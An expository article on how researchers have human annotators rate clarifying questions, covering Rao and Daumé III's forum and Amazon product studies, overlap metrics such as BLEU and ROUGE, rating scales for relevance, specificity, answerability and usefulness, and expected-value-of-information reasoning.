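# How people are asked to rate the usefulness of clarifying questions

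## What a clarifying question is and who can judge it

A clarifying question asks for information that a request leaves out, so that whoever received the request can fulfill it better. Someone who types "How long does it take to get a PhD" into a search engine might usefully be asked "In which field?", because the answer depends on the field. Researchers in natural language processing and information retrieval build systems that ask such questions on technical help forums, in web search and in AI assistants. To learn whether a system asks good questions, they usually have people score the questions, pick the best of a set or rank them. The instructions differ a good deal from study to study, so a score is hard to interpret without them.

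An assistant that can act on a request has to decide at every step whether to ask a question or go ahead. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about search systems. A needless question wastes the person's time, but a coding agent that doesn't ask may build on a wrong guess, so benchmarks such as *ClarEval* (2026) now test coding agents on deliberately ambiguous instructions.

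### Terry's post

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé III, 2018) defines a clarification question as one that asks for information "currently missing from the given context". Rao's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Ask Useful Clarification Questions* (2018), adds that the missing information must be essential to someone who is trying to solve a task or make a decision. Without this condition, a question about any of the countless facts a request leaves out would count as a clarification question.

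Rao and Daumé III open with an example from a forum for users of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. A user called Terry asks for help configuring environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. The post doesn't give enough detail for anyone to solve the problem. Parker, who wants to help, could ask (a) what version of Ubuntu Terry has, (b) what make of wifi card Terry has, or (c) whether Terry is running Ubuntu 14.10 with a specific kernel build on a specific processor architecture.

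Question (a) is the best because Terry can plausibly answer it and the answer is likely to help. Question (b) is also about something the post does not mention, but the make of a wifi card has no obvious bearing on environment variables, so the answer would not help Parker. Question (c) is on the right subject but far too narrow. Terry will probably reply "No" or "I do not know", and neither reply would help Parker much. Parker would learn more from a "yes" to (c) than from any answer to (a), but has to choose a question before hearing the reply, and so has to weigh all the possible replies. Rao and Daumé III formalize this idea as the expected value of a question.

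### Questions that only look similar

Most older research on generating questions concerned reading comprehension, where the task is to write a question that might appear on a standardized test and that a given passage answers. A clarifying question asks for information missing from the request, though its wording can be identical to that of a comprehension question. Rao suggests, as future work, deleting the answer sentence from a comprehension passage so that the original test question becomes a clarifying question about the remaining text.

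This makes the term "answerability" easy to misread. For comprehension questions, it means that the question fits an answer already given, which is how *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it. For clarifying questions, it means that the person who made the request could plausibly give an informative reply. A clarifying question fails if anyone can answer it from the request itself, because it asks for what the person has already said.

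Suggestions are harder to separate from clarifying questions, because forum helpers often phrase advice as a question, such as "have you considered installing X?" Rao and Daumé III found that about 7% of the first question comments on their forum posts were of this kind, and they wrote rules by hand to remove them. *Conversational Information Seeking*, however, reproduces a taxonomy by Braslavski and colleagues (2017) in which "Have you tried to update video card drivers?" counts as a clarifying question, of a type they label "experience". This classification has some merit, because if the answer is "yes, and nothing changed", the helper has learned a fact that was missing from the post. But an annotator may give the driver question a high mark because new drivers would probably fix the problem, in which case the mark reflects the quality of the advice.

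It is also unclear whether a clarifying question can ask for information already given, as when a listener misses a word and asks "The problem with what?" Rao leaves such repairs out of her definition, though she grants that a broader one would cover any question meant to remove confusion or ambiguity. Web search needs a definition closer to the broader one. A query is often only a few words long, and the search engine may have to ask which of several things the searcher means, which part of a large topic they want, or who they are shopping for.

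### Asker, answerer and outside annotator

Three parties could say whether a clarifying question was a good one. Parker, the asker, knows what the answer is for. Parker may have two possible fixes in mind and know exactly which fact would decide between them, but cannot see Terry's machine and does not know whether Terry would be able to find a kernel build number. (When the asker is a search engine or an AI assistant, it has no opinion that a researcher could collect in quite this way.)

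Terry, the answerer, knows the machine, what the request was really about and how much trouble a reply would be, but tends not to know which details matter. If Terry had realized that the version number was important, the post would probably have included it. So Terry can report afterwards whether the exchange led to a working fix, but is less able to say beforehand which question deserves an answer.

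An outside annotator, paid or recruited to judge the question, doesn't know Parker's plan or have Terry's machine, and must imagine both. But researchers can give several annotators the same item under the same instructions, and can ask about questions that nobody ever put to Terry, such as those a new system generates for an old forum post. A lack of subject knowledge can still limit what annotators can judge. Rao and Daumé III hired ten people with experience administering Unix-based systems to judge their forum questions. When Rao later had crowdworkers rate machine-written questions, she used only Amazon product pages because the forum posts were too technical for them.

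All three judge something that depends on more than the question's wording. *Alexpaca* (2023) argues more generally that a question's usefulness depends on who answers it and on who or what uses the answer, so a change in either may call for different questions. Question (c), for example, is a poor one for Terry but might suit a professional administrator who has the build number on the screen. *Alexpaca* concludes that models should learn by interacting with the answerer instead of from hand-made examples. The same argument gives some reason to doubt an annotator who has only a vague idea of who will answer the question or who or what will use the answer. The terms can be confusing because *Conversational Information Seeking* uses "Asker" for the person who wrote the original post (here, Terry).

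### Why researchers do not simply count matching words

A much cheaper method is to measure how many words the system's question shares with a reference, which is a question that a person really asked. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, computes what share of the short word sequences in the system's question also occur in the reference. ROUGE computes how much of the reference appears in the system's question.

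If the reference is Parker's question (a), "Which release is installed?" asks for the same fact but shares no words with it. "What make of wifi card do you have?" rewords the useless question (b), yet five of its eight words appear in (a).

A request can have more than one valid clarifying question. Rao and Daumé III showed pairs of experts a post with ten candidate questions, including the one a forum user had originally asked. For about 85% of the posts, both experts accepted more than two of the ten as valid. Excluding the original question, this was still true for about 60%. Both experts chose the original as the single best question only 20% of the time. Recent systems are designed with this variety in mind. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, generates several questions for one query, each aimed at a different piece of missing information, and then selects among them.

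Nguyen and colleagues tested overlap scores on comprehension questions. They had people write a second valid question for passages that already had one, the reference, and also prepared statements that reused the reference's vocabulary. The new questions got an average ROUGE score of 0.34 and the statements 0.40. The statements had the highest average on all five reference-based measures they tried. Adding machine-written variants of the reference raised the correlation between ROUGE and human ratings of overall quality only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Earlier, *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (2018) had found even weaker correlations on one standard set of comprehension questions, 0.165 for ROUGE and 0.065 for BLEU. Overlap scores probably work even less well for clarifying questions, because two good ones can ask about different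 things, while the writer of a comprehension question has a fixed answer to aim at.

Rao's dissertation compared two models that ask clarifying questions about products on Amazon. One was trained to imitate past questions from product pages, and the other to ask questions whose answers would add something to the page. The imitator had the higher BLEU score, 17.02 to 15.20, even with up to ten references per product, but human raters judged the other model's questions more useful, 0.96 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rao's explanation is that the imitator produces generic questions, and the ten references usually include a generic one to match. The gap in usefulness is small, and the model that the raters favored also scored slightly higher on METEOR, another overlap measure. The stronger evidence against overlap scores is that the reference questions, written by real shoppers, scored only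 0.72 for usefulness, below both models, so an overlap score rewards resemblance to questions that the raters thought comparatively poor.

Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020), in *MIMICS*, a large collection of clarifying questions from the Bing search engine, "strongly discourage" the use of BLEU and ROUGE. They say these overlap scores track neither user satisfaction nor the quality of the clarification, but they report no test of their own. They recommend live experiments with real users or, for researchers without a search engine to experiment on, manual annotation against carefully defined criteria. Researchers still use overlap scores because they are free and anyone can reproduce them. *Towards Asking Clarification Questions for Information Seeking on Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023), for example, reports them next to human ratings. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity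 in Open-Domain QA* (2023) avoids the need for either overlap scores or human ratings by measuring whether the clarifying question leads to better final answers. This works where a known correct answer exists, which is seldom true of a post like Terry's.

### What a protocol consists of

A protocol is the whole arrangement under which annotators produce their labels, and it can have many parts. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers use human raters to evaluate long machine-written texts, examined 284 papers and answered 37 questions about each. For clarifying questions, a few choices matter most.

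One factor is what the annotator sees. In *MIMICS*, annotators first skimmed several pages of search results to get an idea of what the searcher might have wanted, then judged the clarifying question with its candidate answers hidden. *PAQA* (2024) showed raters the ambiguous query, its answers and a written list of its possible readings, so they could check the question against the list instead of working out the readings themselves, as the *MIMICS* annotators had to. It also matters whether annotators see alternative questions. Rao and Daumé III's experts saw all ten candidates in random order. They might have accepted a question about a wifi card on its own, but probably not next to question (a).

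Results listed under "usefulness" in a table may also differ in whose interests the raters were told to consider. Rao and Daumé III put their experts in Parker's place by asking, "If you could only ask one question, which one would you ask?" In Rao's Amazon study, crowdworkers had to think of a potential buyer or current user of the product. *Ask what's missing and what's useful* (2021) uses "more useful to a potential buyer" for product pages and "more useful to the other person in the dialog" for Ubuntu support chats. In *Towards Asking Clarification Questions*, raters choose the question that is more useful "to solve the user request", without being told who it should be useful to.

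Rating tasks also differ in the form of the response. Annotators may answer yes or no, choose a grade such as Good, Fair or Bad, pick one question from a list, or say which of two questions is better (pairwise comparison). Pairwise comparison is easy to explain, but it doesn't show whether both questions were bad. Studies often mix the forms. *Ask what's missing and what's useful*, for example, uses yes-or-no items for relevance and for new information, and a pairwise comparison for usefulness.

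The number of labels per item ranges from two in *PAQA* to seven in *Image-Grounded Conversations* (2017), where crowdworkers rated questions about photographs. *MIMICS* has at least three, and Rao's Amazon study has five. Extra labels cost money, and they help most where annotators disagree, as they often do about usefulness.

Researchers must combine several annotators' labels into one result. *MIMICS* takes a majority vote and brings in more annotators when the first ones disagree. *Image-Grounded Conversations* averages the scores after discarding any annotator whose ratings lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. Rao and Daumé III had only two experts per post and reported results in two ways, counting a question as good if either expert had called it best, or only if both had called it valid. The choice of rule can change which question ranks higher. If five annotators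 rate two questions from 1 to 4, one question might get 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 while the other gets 3 from everybody. The first question then wins by majority vote, 4 to 3, but loses by average, 2.8 to 3.

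## Rating scales for relevance, new information, specificity, answerability and usefulness

Many researchers ask people separately whether a clarifying question is on topic, whether it asks for something new, how specific it is and how useful it is, instead of asking whether it is good. A single fault in a question can lower several of these scores at once. *Answer-based Adversarial Training for Generating Clarification Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2019) prints the wording of every item and every step of its scales. The study is the published version of the Amazon evaluation in Rao's dissertation.

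### Five items for a product page

On a product page, the seller's description takes the place of a request, shoppers ask the questions, and the seller or another customer answers. Rao and Daumé randomly chose 300 descriptions of Amazon Home & Kitchen products from their test set and gathered questions from five sources for each. One was a question that a real shopper had asked about the product. Another was a shopper's question about a similar product, found by a search program. The rest came from three small neural networks, all now obsolete. The imitator had learned to reproduce past questions. The reward-trained model started as an imitator and then learned to prefer questions whose predicted answers seemed to add something to the description. The adversarial model was trained with the same kind of reward, but the program that assigned the reward also kept learning to distinguish the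 model's questions from real ones.

Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight saw one description and one question at a time and answered five items about the question. Five workers judged each question at 5 cents per judgment, for a total of 7,500 judgments and about $375. A worker who spent a minute on each question would earn $3 an hour, which gave workers a reason to answer quickly.

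Three of the items were yes-or-no questions: "Is the question on topic?", "Is the question grammatical?" and "Does the question ask for new information currently not included in the description?" The items on specificity and usefulness each used a five-point scale.

| Score | "How specific is the question?" | How useful it is to "a potential buyer (or a current user)" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Specific pretty much only to this product (or same product from different manufacturer)" | "Useful enough to be included in the product description" |
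| 3 | "Specific to this and other very similar products" | "Useful to a large number of potential buyers (or current users)" |
| 2 | "Generic enough to be applicable to many other products of this type" | "Useful to a small number of potential buyers (or current users)" |
| 1 | "Generic enough to be applicable to any product under Home and Kitchen" | "Useful only to the person asking the question" |
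| 0 | Not applicable: off topic or incomprehensible | Not applicable: off topic, incomprehensible or not seeking new information |

When reporting their results, Rao and Daumé converted usefulness to a yes-or-no score as well, because workers agreed less about it than about any other item. Ratings of 3 and 4 became 1, and lower ratings became 0. They kept the five-step scale for specificity.

| Source of the question | On topic | New information | Useful | Specific (0–4) |
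|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, same product | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 3.38 |
| Shopper, similar product | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 2.87 |
| Imitator | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 3.05 |
| Reward-trained model | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Adversarial model | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 3.52 |

Grammar was hardly an issue, since every source scored at least 0.96 on it.

### Relevance

A relevant question is on the topic of the request. This is the easiest criterion to meet, and all five sources scored between 0.90 and 0.96. An item with so little spread is useful for detecting a very poor system, but of little use for distinguishing between two decent ones.

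The worker has to decide how broadly to interpret "on topic". Parker's question (b), about the wifi card, is on topic if the topic is Terry's computer, but not if it is environment variables. Rao and Daumé also print a forum post from someone whose wifi keeps dropping on a 5 GHz network, and there a helper sensibly asked for the make of the wifi card. So a worker can't judge relevance from the question alone, and one who defines the topic broadly will pass questions that help no one.

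One product in the study was a duvet cover set whose title says it is full size. All three models asked about the king size, for instance "what are the dimensions of the king size?" Rao and Daumé call these questions irrelevant, and workers scored them 0 on both graded scales. The problem with the questions is that they assume something false about the product. A rater could still defend a "yes" on both relevance and new information, because size is a natural topic for bedding and the description doesn't give king-size dimensions.

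*Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) has a separate yes-or-no item for logicality. A question fails if it is nonsense in itself ("does the lid have a lid?") or doesn't suit the product (asking how many bottles a bottle holds). The products came from the same Amazon category that Rao and Daumé used. Four annotators rated questions from eight sources about 100 products, with three questions per product from each source. Two annotators rated each question.

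Zhang and Zhu's results suggest that logicality should have its own item. Their model first predicts keywords for a question about the product, then generates a question around them. Its best version was on topic more often than an imitator (0.96 against 0.91) but logical less often (0.86 against 0.94). For a wooden headboard, for example, the model predicted the keywords "mattress", "box" and "spring" and generated "does it have a box spring?", which makes sense for a whole bed but not for a headboard. With only a relevance item, some annotators would have passed this question because it concerns beds, and others would have failed it because it makes no sense.

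*PAQA*, a dataset of ambiguous factual queries, defines "relevance" much more strictly, as how well the clarifying question covers the query's list of possible readings. Annotators could rate a question irrelevant, partially relevant or fully relevant. For a query about when England last made the quarter-final of the World Cup, the dataset's clarifying question asks whether the person means the men's or the women's tournament. One system trained on the dataset asked instead whether the person wanted the year or the date of the quarter-final. That question is on topic, so it would pass Rao and Daumé's item, but it should get the lowest grade on *PAQA*'s scale because it doesn't distinguish the men's tournament from the women's.

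Annotators rated 100 clarifying questions that a language model had written for the dataset, and found 81 fully relevant, 18 partially relevant and one irrelevant. All but one of the partially relevant questions were for queries with six or more interpretations. The model tended to group these interpretations or leave some out, which *PAQA* considers better than asking a question with a long list of options, especially if the system can ask again. If so, the question rated most relevant isn't always the one that would work best in conversation.

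The annotators rejected only one clarifying question, "Are you looking for a hotel in Komatsu or Hayakawa?" The possible interpretations concerned a Japanese hotel that one family has run for 1,300 years, in either Komatsu or Hayakawa. The question names both places, so it does rather well by the coverage definition. *PAQA* attributes the low grade to the phrasing, which sounds like an offer to book a room, and calls the case a likely false negative. The annotators seem to have used the everyday meaning of relevance, even though their instructions defined it as coverage.

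### New information

A question seeks new information if it asks for something the request does not already say. To judge this, an annotator has to read the whole description, whereas the title is often enough to judge relevance. The annotator also has to notice when the description already gives the requested information in different words.

Zhang and Zhu give the example of a set of two dining chairs whose product title lists the color as "blue grey". A model generated the question "what is the color of the chair?" Zhang and Zhu class the question as repetitive, but they warn that an annotator may miss this because the word "color" never appears in the text. Another question about the same chairs, "is this a set of 2 chairs or just one?", is easier to catch because the title contains the words "set of 2".

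No instruction quite settles whether a question about a chair's color asks for new information. A shopper who has read "blue grey" might still ask about the color to find out whether the chair is more blue or more grey. Whether that is new information depends on how exact an answer the shopper wants, but the annotator sees only the wording. Under Zhang and Zhu's guideline, a question that asks for the color of a "blue chair" gets a zero, which at least makes the labels consistent.

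In Rao and Daumé's study, real shoppers' questions scored 0.93 for new information, so workers thought that about one in fourteen asked for something the description already said. The networks' questions scored lower, between 0.85 and 0.88. Zhang and Zhu raised their own model's score from 0.80 to 0.85 with a hand-made filter that drops a keyword when the description already covers it. For example, for a pillow whose title gives its measurements, the filter removed "size", and the model asked about a zipper instead.

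A question can ask for new information without being useful. The questions that the search program borrowed from similar products scored highest in the study for new information (0.95) and lowest for usefulness (0.68). Product descriptions leave out so much that it is easy to ask about something missing. *Ask what's missing and what's useful* addresses this with a two-stage model, which first compares a text with similar texts to find what is missing, then selects which of the missing facts would be useful. The model counts a fact as missing only if similar texts usually state it and this one doesn't, whereas Rao and Daumé's workers could say "yes" to a question about anything the description left out.

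### Specificity

On the scale in the table above, specificity is how closely a question is tied to the particular request rather than to any request of its kind. Zhang and Zhu describe it by how many products a question fits. "What is the voltage of this machine?" applies only to electrical goods, so it is more specific than a question that fits almost any product.

On a scale like Rao and Daumé's, specificity means how closely a question is tied to the post it responds to, although in ordinary speech a specific question is often one that asks something narrow. Parker's question (c), about one exact combination of Ubuntu version, kernel build and processor, is extremely narrow, since any other combination gets a "no". But Parker could put it to almost anyone on the forum, whatever their problem, so it would belong near the generic end of the scale. "What did you type when you tried to set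 the variables?" leaves the answer wide open, but it would rate as more specific because it makes sense only for a post like Terry's.

The Amazon ratings contain a similar case. A real shopper asked about the duvet cover set, "How long will it take to ship this to my pin code?" The question received a 1 for specificity, the only rating the scale allows for a question that could be asked about any product in the store. An annotator who thought "specific" meant detailed might have given it a 4, because it asks for one fact about one address.

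Rao separates the two senses of specificity in a later chapter of her dissertation, where she builds a model that writes generic or specific questions on demand. Earlier work by Louis and Nenkova on news articles had defined a specific sentence as one that contains a lot of detail, which a reader can judge from the sentence alone. Rao wanted to know how specific a clarifying question was to the product. She found that people had great trouble labeling a question as generic or specific without seeing what else had been asked about the same product, so she showed annotators two questions together and asked them which was more specific, or whether both were equally specific. For example, "Are they ok for induction stove?" is hard to label on its own, but it is clearly more specific than "Where are they made?"

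To label single questions, Rao paired each question with two others about the same product and had five annotators judge each pair. A judgment counted as 1 if the annotator found the question more specific than the other one, −1 if less specific, and 0 for a tie. Rao weighted each judgment by the platform's estimate of the annotator's reliability and averaged the results. Questions with an average of 0 or more were labeled specific and the rest generic. Of 3,310 questions, 2,034 were labeled generic. The labels are relative, so a question about where a product was made could count as specific if both questions it was compared with were equally general, since two ties give an average of exactly 0. On the five-step scale, the same question would get a 1 no matter which questions it was paired with.

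Rao then trained a program to predict these labels, partly from signs of detail that Louis and Nenkova had used. Question length and number of nouns, taken alone, predicted the label correctly 55% of the time, which is worse than calling every question generic (61%). This fits the idea that a detailed question need not be tied to its product, but the evidence isn't strong, because two measures of similarity between the wording of a question and the description, which should predict the label better, were correct only 59% and 55% of the time. Using all the signs together, the program was correct 73% of the time.

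Annotators can use a specificity scale very differently even when its steps are identical. Zhang and Zhu copied steps 1 to 4 from Rao and Daumé and sampled products from the same test set. When their annotators rated one question per source, the shoppers' questions averaged 2.68, against 3.38 from Rao and Daumé's workers. The imitators scored 1.45 in Zhang and Zhu's study and 3.05 in Rao and Daumé's. Zhang and Zhu's annotators were probably stricter about what counts as "specific to this and other very similar products", and they also had a detailed guideline with examples. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the imitators, but the shoppers' questions come from the same pool. Faulty questions don't explain the gap either, because Zhang and Zhu's annotators found practically all the shoppers' questions grammatical, relevant and logical. Comparing specificity scores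 from different studies is therefore of little use.

A more specific question isn't always more useful. "Is it waterproof?", asked about a shower curtain, got 4 for usefulness but only 2 for specificity, because it applies to many similar products. Another question, about whether the duvet cover set can be used as it is or needs something bought to put inside, got 4 for specificity but 1 for usefulness. Rao points out that a support agent may want generic questions at the start of a conversation, to learn what kind of problem the person has, and specific ones later. A specificity score doesn't measure whether a question suits its stage of the conversation.

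### Answerability

A clarifying question is answerable if the person asked could plausibly give an informative answer. Parker's question (c) is not answerable, since Terry would probably reply "no" or "I do not know".

Most of these protocols have no item for answerability. Neither Rao and Daumé nor Zhang and Zhu asked their annotators whether anybody could answer the question, and *PAQA*'s annotators judged only relevance and how natural the question sounded. Annotators may still consider answerability when they rate something else. Rao and Daumé's workers give an incomprehensible question a 0 for usefulness, and nobody can answer a question they can't understand. But a clear question can also be unanswerable. One shopper asked about shipping to "my pin code" without giving the code, so neither the seller nor another customer could have said how many days it would take. The question got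 a 1 for usefulness, the score for questions that are useful only to the person asking. That score fits, but it doesn't show that even the shopper was unlikely to get an answer.

*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has two criteria that come close, though only language models applied them. "Clarity" covers whether the searcher would find the question easy to understand. "Question complexity" covers whether the question brings in technical terms or assumptions that were not in the searcher's query. For the query "Tell me about atypical squamous cells", one of the paper's systems asked which cytopathological techniques the searcher was interested in. The searcher in this example wants to know what such cells mean on a pap smear, and probably can't name any of these techniques.

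The human-written question for the same query, "Would you like to know if there is a cure?", is easy to understand and answer. The literal answer, "no", would give the search engine almost no new information. In the dataset, however, the answerer adds that they want to know what the cells mean on a pap smear, which is all the system needs. An annotator who rates this question for answerability has to guess how much the answerer will add. This is one reason why it is harder to write an item for answerability than for relevance or new information, which an annotator can check against the text.

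Answerability matters a great deal in medicine, where the answerer is often a patient. *ALFA* (2025), a method for training language models to ask follow-up questions in clinical reasoning, treats the quality of a question as complex and dependent on context, so it splits the goal into separate attributes instead of telling the model to ask good questions. An example shows why answerability should be one of them. A doctor might learn most from a patient's potassium level, but few patients know it, while nearly all can say when the pain began. An annotator who scores only how much the answer would help with the diagnosis would rank the potassium question first.

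### Usefulness

Usefulness is how much answering the question helps to meet the request. The meaning is fairly clear on a forum, where there is a problem to solve, but a product description has no such problem, so Rao and Daumé's workers had to imagine a buyer or user.

The top step of their scale is for questions "useful enough to be included in the product description", which presumably means that the answer should go there. A seller writes one description for all customers, so a fact belongs in it only if a good many of them want to know it. The lower steps are for questions useful to a large number of buyers, to a small number, and finally only to the person asking. The scale therefore measures usefulness by how many people would want the answer, not by how much it would matter to each of them.

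In Rao and Daumé's first example, a shopper asks whether an 18-piece set of non-stick pans works on an induction stove and learns that it doesn't, because the pans are aluminum. That answer lets anyone with an induction stove rule out the set. But a worker who believes that few buyers have such stoves should choose step 2, which the researchers convert to a score of 0. A question that many buyers would find mildly interesting gets a score of 1.

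Real shoppers' questions scored 0.72, while the adversarial model's scored 0.96. Rao and Daumé explain that the shoppers' questions were more often useful only to the person who asked. The question about shipping to a pin code got a 1, as did a comment from the owner of a combined fan and humidifier, "i can not get the humidifier to work". The adversarial model asked whether the same fan had an automatic shut-off, and that question got a 4. Questions borrowed from similar products support the explanation, since shoppers wrote those too and they scored even lower, at 0.68. Rao and Daumé left the real questions about the same product out of their significance tests, so they report no test of the gap between 0.72 and 0.96, though with 300 products it is too large to be an accident of sampling. The gap does not show that the questions were bad ones for the shoppers who asked them.

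The shoppers' questions score higher than the models' under another definition of usefulness. Zhang and Zhu counted how many of each source's three questions were useful, meaning that they had no fault (such as being ungrammatical, irrelevant or illogical) and didn't repeat another question in the group. The shoppers averaged 2.68 useful questions out of three, and the best model 1.76. Part of this gap comes from the rule about repetition, because models repeat themselves more than people do. But the shoppers still lead if repeats count, with 2.80 faultless questions out of three (93%) against 2.14 (71%) for the best system, which is now the imitator. In Rao and Daumé's study, the imitator led the shoppers by 0.91 to 0.72. The two imitators weren't identical, but both studies used the same pool of shoppers' questions, and the order reversed when "useful" changed from "many people would want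 to know" to "there is nothing wrong with it".

Rao and Daumé's scale also has no step for a question that is on topic and asks for something new but would help nobody. Even the lowest step above zero is for questions that would benefit the person asking. That is reasonable for a shopper's question, since at least one person wanted the answer, but less so for a machine's question, which perhaps nobody ever wanted to ask. "Is it waterproof?" got 4 for one shower curtain but 1 for another, whose description says that its extra width keeps the water in. The workers may have thought the answer obvious and chosen 1, "useful only to the person asking", because no lower mark fit.

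Siro and colleagues leave more of the interpretation to human annotators. They wrote a definition of usefulness only for their language-model judges, based on how much a question would improve the system's response. As the paper describes the task, human workers ranked five questions from "most helpful" to "least helpful", which they could take to mean helpful to the search engine or to the searcher.

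### When one zero covers several faults

Rao and Daumé present their five items as separate, but the usefulness score depends partly on the others. A question must get a 0 for usefulness if it is off topic, incomprehensible or not seeking new information, so a worker who answers "no" on relevance or new information must also give it a 0 for usefulness. This makes some sense, since such a question can hardly be useful, but it means that a low average for usefulness may come from any of several faults.

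Under the rule, workers who answer "no" on new information must give the question a 0 for usefulness. If they follow it and the average includes those zeros, no source can score higher for usefulness than for new information. But all three models did, including the adversarial model, which scored 0.87 for new information and 0.96 for usefulness. So either workers broke the rule, or the researchers left the zeros out of the average.

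There is some evidence for each explanation. One shopper asked whether a set of mopping cloths required a new cloth for every cleaning, although the description says the cloths can be washed and reused hundreds of times. Under the rule, this question should have got a 0 for usefulness, but it got a 2. Rao's dissertation, however, labels the bottom step "N/A" instead of giving it a number, and converts only steps 1 to 4 into the yes-or-no score. The results are the same in both versions, so the zeros quite likely never entered the average.

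If so, the 0.96 is the share of useful questions among those that passed the other tests. Since only 87% of the adversarial model's questions asked for something new, at most about 84% of all its questions were useful. The same calculation gives at most 67% for the shoppers. The model still scores higher, but by roughly 17 points instead of 24. The lower figure is the one that measures how often a system asks a useful question, but readers can't be sure of it from the published scores.

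The specificity scale has a similar rule. Rao and Daumé told their workers to give a 0 to questions that were off topic or incomprehensible, but not to questions that repeated the description. A question can therefore be specific and ask for nothing new, like the one about the mopping cloths, which got a 4. If the zeros count in the average, an off-topic question lowers a system's score more than a very generic one, and a low specificity score may be a sign of poor relevance. Zhang and Zhu extended the zero to ungrammatical and illogical questions, but their annotators don't seem to have applied it every time. One model asked whether a dining chair would fit on a table, which Zhang and Zhu list as illogical but report with a specificity score of 2.

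## Expected usefulness: judging a question before its answer is known

Raters normally see the request and the clarifying question but no answer. Because the question's usefulness depends on the answer, they have to imagine the possible answers and how much each would help. Rating instructions rarely mention this step, although it can lead two people following the same instructions to disagree.

### The expected value of a question

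Rao and Daumé III describe this step with a formula. They borrow the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from decision theory, where it measures how much it would be worth to learn a fact before making a choice. For a post p and a question q, they write

EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

where the sum covers every possible answer a. P(a | p, q) is the probability of getting that answer to that question. U(p + a) is the utility of the post with the answer added, by which they mean how complete it would then be. To value a question, one lists the possible replies, multiplies the utility after each reply by the probability of that reply, and adds up the results. The word "perfect" signals an assumption that the reply is true.

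The formula as written gives the expected utility of the post after the exchange, so even a pointless question gets credit for the utility the post already had. Subtracting U(p), the utility of the post as it stands, gives the gain from asking. U(p) is the same for every question about the post, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The subtraction matters only when someone has to decide whether to ask a question at all.

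Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and Terry's forum post about environment variables has a utility of 0.4 as it stands. All figures in this example are invented.

| Question | Chance of the hoped-for answer | Utility after that answer | Utility otherwise | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ubuntu version | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| (b) Make of wifi card | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.418 | 0.018 |
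| (c) Exact version, kernel and processor | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.4725 | 0.0725 |

Question (c) could lead to the best outcome, 0.9, but only if Terry runs exactly that combination. A "no" rules out one configuration, so it improves the post slightly, to 0.45. The expected value is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4725 for (c) and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 for (a).

Now suppose a second rater accepts every figure except the chance that Terry knows the version, which this rater puts at only 0.15 because they think Terry is a beginner. The value of (a) falls to 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.46, and (c) now ranks first. The order changes once the chance drops below about 0.18. Both raters used the same definition and did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how experienced Terry is. A more precise definition of usefulness would not resolve this disagreement, but giving the raters a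 line about Terry's experience might.

The second rater also has to believe that Terry could answer (c) without being able to answer (a). This is possible because checking a stated value can be easier than supplying one. *Alexpaca* similarly notes that more people can say whether Beethoven was born before 1800 than can give his birthday. But if Terry had only a 0.15 chance of being able to answer (c), the value of (c) would drop to about 0.41, and (a) would again have the highest value.

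Rao and Daumé III's system estimated these quantities from old threads. It took its possible answers from similar posts and used similarities in wording to estimate how likely each one was. It learned utility from examples in which a post's real question and answer counted as 1 and those borrowed from other posts counted as 0. It therefore learned to predict what people on this forum would ask and answer about a post, more than what would solve Terry's problem.

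The expected-value calculation seems to have helped a little. For 27.7% of posts, the system's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a comparable network without the calculation. But when the researchers removed the original question from the candidates, they found no significant difference between the networks.

### Informative questions that help nobody

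Raters can also disagree about U. The make of Terry's wifi card would add a fact to the post, so a rater who took "complete" literally might give (b) much more than 0.42.

The same difficulty affects methods that score a question by information gain, or how much the answer reduces uncertainty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object that this measure doesn't account for what the information is for, so a question can score highly without being relevant to the task. Terry might have any of dozens of wifi cards, so the answer to (b) would remove a lot of uncertainty about the machine but almost none about the fix. The researchers prefer to value a question by how much its answer would improve the assistant's next action.

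The objection is weaker when the uncertainty is about the response itself. *CLAIM* has five language models respond to the same query, groups the responses by meaning and calculates their entropy, which is high when the models disagree. It then simulates an answer to a clarifying question, repeats the procedure and counts the drop in entropy as the information gain. Asking for the make of a wifi card would probably score low, because the answer would hardly change what the models advise about environment variables. But a question would also score well if its answer led the models to agree on bad advice.

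*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests the difference directly. The benchmark scores each piece of hidden information by its effect on the decision, and includes control items that reveal something about the situation but do not affect the decision. The paper also cites a study of a hidden-board game in which asking questions with high information gain did not by itself improve play. Similar control items would be a good check on human raters, since anyone who marks one as useful is probably rating how informative the question is.

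### Rating before or after the answer

Researchers can collect a rating before the answer is available, after it arrives, or after the response based on it. They usually collect it before the answer is available. Rao and Daumé III's experts saw only posts and candidate questions, and the experts and general users who compared *CLAIM* with other systems saw only the query and the two outputs.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the rater and checked it against human annotators. The model is given the conversation up to the question, without the reply or the outcome, and scores the question from 0 to 10. A question should score high only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the agent cannot look it up, the task depends on it and the user can supply it. Asking for a shopper's size can therefore score well, but asking for a price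 that is on the product page cannot. These instructions make new information and answerability part of usefulness, though the score still depends on a guess about whether this user knows the answer.

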